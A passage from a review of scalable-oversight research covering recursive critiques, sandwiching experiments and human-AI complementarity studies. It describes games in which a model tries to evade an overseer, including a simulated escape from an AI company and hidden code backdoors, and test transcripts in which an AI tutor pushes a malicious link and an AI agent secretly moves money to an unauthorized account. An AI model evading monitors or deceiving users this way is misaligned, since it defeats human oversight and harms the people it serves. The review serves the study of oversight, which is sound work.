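A critic's work could itself be critiqued, which would add a second level. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, asked whether judging becomes easier at each level. A first-order critic compares two answers to a multiple-choice question, then answers it. A second-order critic compares two of these critiques, with the original answers still in view, and answers the question again. A third-order critic does the same with two second-order critiques.

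They first tested this without AI, using 32 university graduates and 64 questions per subject. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66 per cent for plain answers to 83 per cent for critiques, 91 per cent for second-order critiques and 94 per cent for third-order critiques. In English reading, it rose from 49 to 58, 61 and 67 per cent.

Each higher level also takes more work, so Wen and colleagues compared it with majority votes that took about the same effort. A second-order critique uses two answers, two critiques and a final judgment, which together take about as much effort as five plain answers. In the five subjects tested, its lead over the best of these votes ranged from 0 to 4 percentage points. Third-order critiques led by about 3 points in mathematics and 4 in English. Much of the improvement therefore came from consulting more people, and arranging them in levels added little.

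The second experiment is closer to oversight, because people judged AI-written answers and critiques on questions where the models did better than the people. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test and model | People alone | Model alone | People shown AI answers | With AI critiques added | With second-order AI critiques added |
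|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44 | 46 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44 | 63 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| English, smaller model | 34 | 52 | 59 | 67 | 64 |
| English, larger model | 34 | 66 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

Seeing two AI answers was enough for people to score higher than they did unaided and higher than the model. Adding critiques raised accuracy in three of the four cases, but adding second-order critiques lowered it in three. If these tests also had 64 questions each, the changes from one level to the next would be one to five questions. Those changes are too small to establish a decline, but they don't support the claim that oversight gets easier at every level either.

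Wen and colleagues also had AI do all the judging, and in most cases critiques at any level gave little or no improvement over the first answers. On hard mathematics problems, a mid-sized Qwen2.5 model's accuracy rose only from 31.7 to 35.9 per cent over three levels of critique. When both of the answers it compared were wrong, its critique reached the right answer only 1.1 per cent of the time, so almost all of these mistakes carried over to the next level. Stronger models may do better.

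### When a longer chain of overseers helps

Engels and colleagues treat each level of oversight as a contest between an overseer and a model trying to evade oversight. They had AI models play four such games against each other and estimated how the overseer's chances of winning depend on the gap in general ability between the two players. They measured this gap in Elo points, the unit used for chess ratings, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

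At a gap of 400 points, with the best number of levels for each game, oversight had an estimated 9.4 per cent chance of success in a simulated escape from an AI company, 10.0 per cent in detecting a hidden backdoor in code, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, and 51.7 per cent in debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. Engels and colleagues ran only single steps of oversight and calculated the results for chains from fitted curves. In a real chain, a mistake at one level might make mistakes at the next more or less likely.

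In their model, extra levels are worth having when the benefit of dividing a large gap into smaller ones outweighs the risk of failure that each level adds. Suppose the first overseer is 1,000 points below the model at the top, and skill in the game rises point for point with general ability. Suppose also that the overseer's role in the game gives it a 600-point advantage against an equally capable opponent. In a single step, the overseer is still 400 points behind and succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With five steps of 200 points, each overseer is 400 points ahead and succeeds 91 per cent of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 62 per cent of the time.

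Without the 600-point advantage, a single step succeeds 0.3 per cent of the time and five steps 0.08 per cent, so adding levels lowers the chance of success. A critic is meant to provide that advantage by making flaws easier to check than to hide, so researchers need to show that it helps at a single level before expecting a hierarchy to work.

### Critics and AI graders at the laboratories

It is unclear how much of this work has been used to train commercial models. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) state that there is no documented case of leading AI laboratories using such scalable oversight protocols in production, but they say this in passing and cite no survey of laboratory practice. Their statement also doesn't address how much laboratories use AI graders, which score a model's output without helping a person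 judge it.

CriticGPT is not a clear counterexample. OpenAI tested it on real ChatGPT training data, but McAleese and colleagues report only what the reviewers found, not the results of training a model on the corrected ratings. More recently, Zeeb (2026) claimed in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, a post on the company Vellum's blog, that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI release whose training earlier OpenAI models supervised. This would be recursive reward modeling, the hierarchy proposed in 2018, only if the earlier models helped people reach better judgments. "Supervised" could also mean that they graded answers by themselves or watched the training run for faults.

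There is better evidence that laboratories use AI to review the code their own staff rely on. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who says Anthropic has reached a stage of development where automatic reviews are among the safeguards and people step in only in exceptional cases. They also quote an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who wrote that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read the first one's output. In these examples AI review largely replaces human reading, whereas OpenAI's critics were meant to improve it.

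The evidence is less encouraging for judging research itself. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model matched experienced researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

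## Testing people who judge with AI help, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's critic models helped people find more flaws, but finding more flaws doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. To check verdicts, researchers need questions that they can answer but their participants can't. Ajeya Cotra proposed a test of this kind in 2021 and called it sandwiching. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic worked out the design and ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

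### How sandwiching works

In a sandwiching experiment, a model is more capable at a task than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They may train, prompt or cross-examine it, but they may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have written. The experts judge how well the non-experts did, and take part only at the end.

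For example, a group of people without medical training might want sound health advice from a language model. The model was trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed posts. The group might ask the same question in many ways and accept only advice that stays consistent. Doctors would then judge that advice.

The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it performs well, and the experts compare it with a model trained under the experts' own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again. The aim is a method that lets non-experts succeed at the first attempt and know they have, because nobody can run the outer loop if a model surpasses every expert.

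Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The first change leaves out distillation. They argue that this matters little, because anyone who can reliably get right answers out of a model can probably train on those answers later. The second change limits the test to questions with one clear answer.

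### The 2022 experiment

Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained as an assistant. Five people answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which range from high-school to professional level. Another five answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes per question. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

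One person in each group scored so high alone (84 and 89 per cent) that the model could help them little, so Bowman and colleagues excluded both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the other eight.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model, asked directly | 57 | 59 |
| Model, using the best of 20 lines of reasoning | 66 | 67 |
| People with the model | 75 | 77 |
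| Four people with the model, votes pooled | 78 | 86 |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90 | 94 |

Participants asked the model for more than the answer. On exam questions, they asked for definitions and single facts first, or asked about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation between questions. On the stories, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and looked for it in the text. This resembles the person's role in iterated amplification, a role that an algorithm had filled in 2018.

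The results still fall short of reliable oversight. With the model's help, participants' average confidence on MMLU rose from 54 to 80 per cent, a larger increase than in accuracy. When the pooled vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time. Some participants accepted false claims that sounded plausible because they knew too little to challenge them.

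Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. Nobody overseeing a model on unsolved problems would have this feedback. Participants seem to have learned little from it, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 per cent between the first and second halves of the work. But it meant they did not have to do the hardest part of sandwiching, which is deciding without an answer key that a method is good enough.

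### Judgment or deference

People could have reached these scores without judging the model's answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the 2022 data and found that participants were less likely to answer an MMLU question correctly when their conversation went beyond one exchange. They suggest that a simple strategy would explain this, in which participants gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

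A rough calculation shows that this would be enough. Suppose a person knows some of the answers and guesses among four choices on the rest. To score 57 per cent, that person must know about 43 answers in 100. If the model gets 57 per cent of the other 57 questions right, it adds about 32, for a total of 75, the same score that people reached with the model. This generously assumes that the model does as well on the questions people can't answer as on the others. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72 per cent, below the actual 77, perhaps because people could check the model's quotations against the story.

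The strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that few participants could answer, on law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions. They scored 55 per cent alone and 71 per cent after talking to an OpenAI model, which had scored 75 per cent when asked directly. The participants had instructions based on the questioning techniques from 2022, but they would still have done better to accept the model's answer every time.

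In a second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning for each of 48 such questions, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Their final accuracy was 73 to 74 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for GPT-4. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also scored 73 per cent.

The research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. A person who confirms five true statements in an answer to a legal question may feel surer of its conclusion, even if that conclusion depends on a sixth statement that is false. In the first study, people who read arguments for both answers before talking to the model were more accurate when the model was wrong, though not significantly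 more accurate overall.

### Evidence instead of verdicts

Complementarity, in which human and AI judgments combined are more accurate than either alone, is not the usual outcome. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, achieved it at Google DeepMind on a realistic task, checking the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the majority. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people and 80.6 per cent for their majority votes.

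Jain and colleagues first combined human and AI judgments without letting people see the AI's work. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the people's majority vote. This sent 280 sentences to people, who got 71.3 per cent right, compared with 60.5 per cent for the AI. The difference of about 30 sentences, or 1.6 per cent of the whole set, raised overall accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent. They picked the cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the true gain may be smaller.

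They then tested nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Only showing the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. It raised accuracy from 71 to 79 per cent when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64 per cent, compared with 62 without help). People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached about 85 per cent when the AI was right, but they over-relied on it and did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, which canceled the benefit.

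In a larger run, majority votes by people who had seen the evidence brought the combined accuracy to 91.3 per cent. Some of them may have practised in earlier rounds, which could explain part of the gain. By the last round, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent on the full set, and showing evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues conclude that the right kind of help changes as people become more skilled.

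### Delegating subtasks

Rishub Jain later directed a broader test. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with some 420 people on science, reasoning, fact-finding, long texts and the detection of deception. On the 952 test questions, GPT-5 mini was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the majority vote of the human participants was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The best rule for choosing between the human and AI answers based on confidence scored 69.3 per cent, or about four more correct answers than GPT-5 mini alone. The study was too small to tell whether a difference of this size was real.

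People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying those questions. On deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. People could use AI tools for research as long as they did not rely on them entirely, so they were not strictly unaided.

Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of help on the questions where GPT-5 mini was least confident. In the first, people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their individual accuracy rose from 44 to 61 per cent when the AI was right, but only from 19 to 25 per cent when it was wrong, a rise that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people adopted its suggestion 61 per cent of the time.

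The second kind, subtask delegation, is closely related to iterated amplification but reverses the roles. GPT-5 mini split the question instead of the person, producing about nine subtasks on average. It answered them, asked people for help where its confidence was below 0.8, and combined the results into a final answer. The table counts correct answers, with people's answers decided by majority vote.

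| Type of question | Questions | People alone | AI alone | With delegation | Subtasks sent to people (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that require several searches | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 49 |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 33 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 21 |
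| Deception by an AI assistant | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 | 2 to 13 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 | 20 |

Delegation worked best on factual questions that require several look-ups in sequence, because people could research each one separately. On the stories, delegation did better than people alone but only matched the AI, which had answered nearly every subtask itself. The science questions often required weighing several constraints at once. On some of them, the AI answered every subtask itself with high confidence but reasoned incorrectly, and nothing in the final step could catch the mistake.

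Delegation got every deception question wrong, which was worse than adding nothing. In one transcript, an AI tutor tries to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5 mini split this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent secretly moves money to an unauthorized account, and the 14 subtasks dealt with spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of these subtasks was to judge whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, which was the question people were supposed to answer. About a third of the transcripts in the full collection were innocent, so a system that always answered "not suspicious" would probably have got a few right. A score of zero suggests that some final answers did not address the question.

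This failure came from how GPT-5 mini split the question, and a person might have split it better. Someone who wanted to know whether the tutor was honest could have asked why it kept returning to the link. Christiano and colleagues relied on the person to keep track of the question's purpose, whereas subtask delegation left that to the model. Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's behavior instead of the topic.

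### Fewer corrections with help

A follow-up from October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used 3,957 questions and 416 people. The researchers picked safety-related tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes, such as spotting dangerous plans and deceptive answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3 per cent of the time, and the most common answer among three unaided people was right 62.5 per cent of the time. Their results overlapped as follows:

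| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8 | 12.7 |
| People wrong | 15.5 | 22.0 |

Someone who always knew whom to believe would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 per cent. People also complemented each AI model better than the other model did. On the held-out test questions, always choosing correctly between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9 per cent, compared with 78 to 79 per cent for always choosing correctly between either model and people.

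Sonnet got 34.7 per cent of the questions wrong. Without help, people answered 36.7 per cent of these correctly, or 12.7 per cent of all questions. When they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, they were right on only 20.6 per cent of the questions Sonnet got wrong, or 7.1 per cent of all questions. The ceiling on combined accuracy, which is the share of questions that either people or Sonnet got right, therefore fell from 78.0 to about 72.4 per cent. People's overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent, because they did better on the questions that Sonnet got right.

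The researchers had tried to prevent this by shuffling the candidates and hiding Sonnet's confidence. Even so, on one deception task, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right. Sonnet's rationale for its first choice may have been the most persuasive.

In the second method, a revised form of subtask delegation, Gemini had to explain how each subtask related to the original question. People's overall accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent, but their accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Measuring only overall accuracy would have hidden this decline. In the largest set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

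The researchers tried to recover some of the potential gain by using confidence to choose between human and AI answers. They tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, the chosen answers scored on average 0.3 points lower than those from the better source alone, whether human or AI.

They caution that the comparisons between helped and unhelped people are observational and do not show that the help caused the differences. Each method also used a different model, so the results don't establish which method is better. On two sets of factual questions, the AI models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people.

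### Comparing 2022 with 2026

In 2022, people working with a model beat the model's best score by about ten points, but four years later the gains were close to zero. Stronger models may have left people with less to add. Results on QuALITY, the one question set used by both Bowman and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, fit this explanation. Individuals without AI help scored about the same in both experiments (49 and 52 per cent), while the AI's score rose from 67 to 81 per cent, above the 77 per cent that people had reached with help in 2022. Combining human and AI answers added nothing in the later experiment.

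But the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish a trend. In 2022, eight selected people questioned a model freely over 100 questions each and learned the answer every time. In the study by Xu and colleagues, crowd workers answered about 18 questions in an hour, and their answers were mostly combined with the AI's by choosing between the two after each had answered separately. Jain and colleagues saw individual accuracy rise by more than seven points between rounds, apparently through practice, so a difference in experience could matter as much as a difference in models. The choice of questions matters too, since Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI does much better than ordinary people. None of these teams gave the same people the same task with progressively stronger models.

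Over-reliance is better established because it appeared with several models and kinds of task. It matters for recursive reward modeling, where AI help is supposed to expose errors that the user would otherwise miss.

None of the teams trained a model on verdicts that people had reached with AI help, though Recchia and colleagues tried something close. They showed GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation and told it to question itself in the same way on 72 new questions. The best of the 192 participants' conversations raised its accuracy from 75 to 85 per cent, though some of that gain may be luck, given how many conversations they tried. They also trained GPT-4o on 72 records of online research by their two most accurate participants, who had both worked without AI. The trained model wrote similar records for 362 new questions, but GPT-4o did no better with these records than when asked directly.
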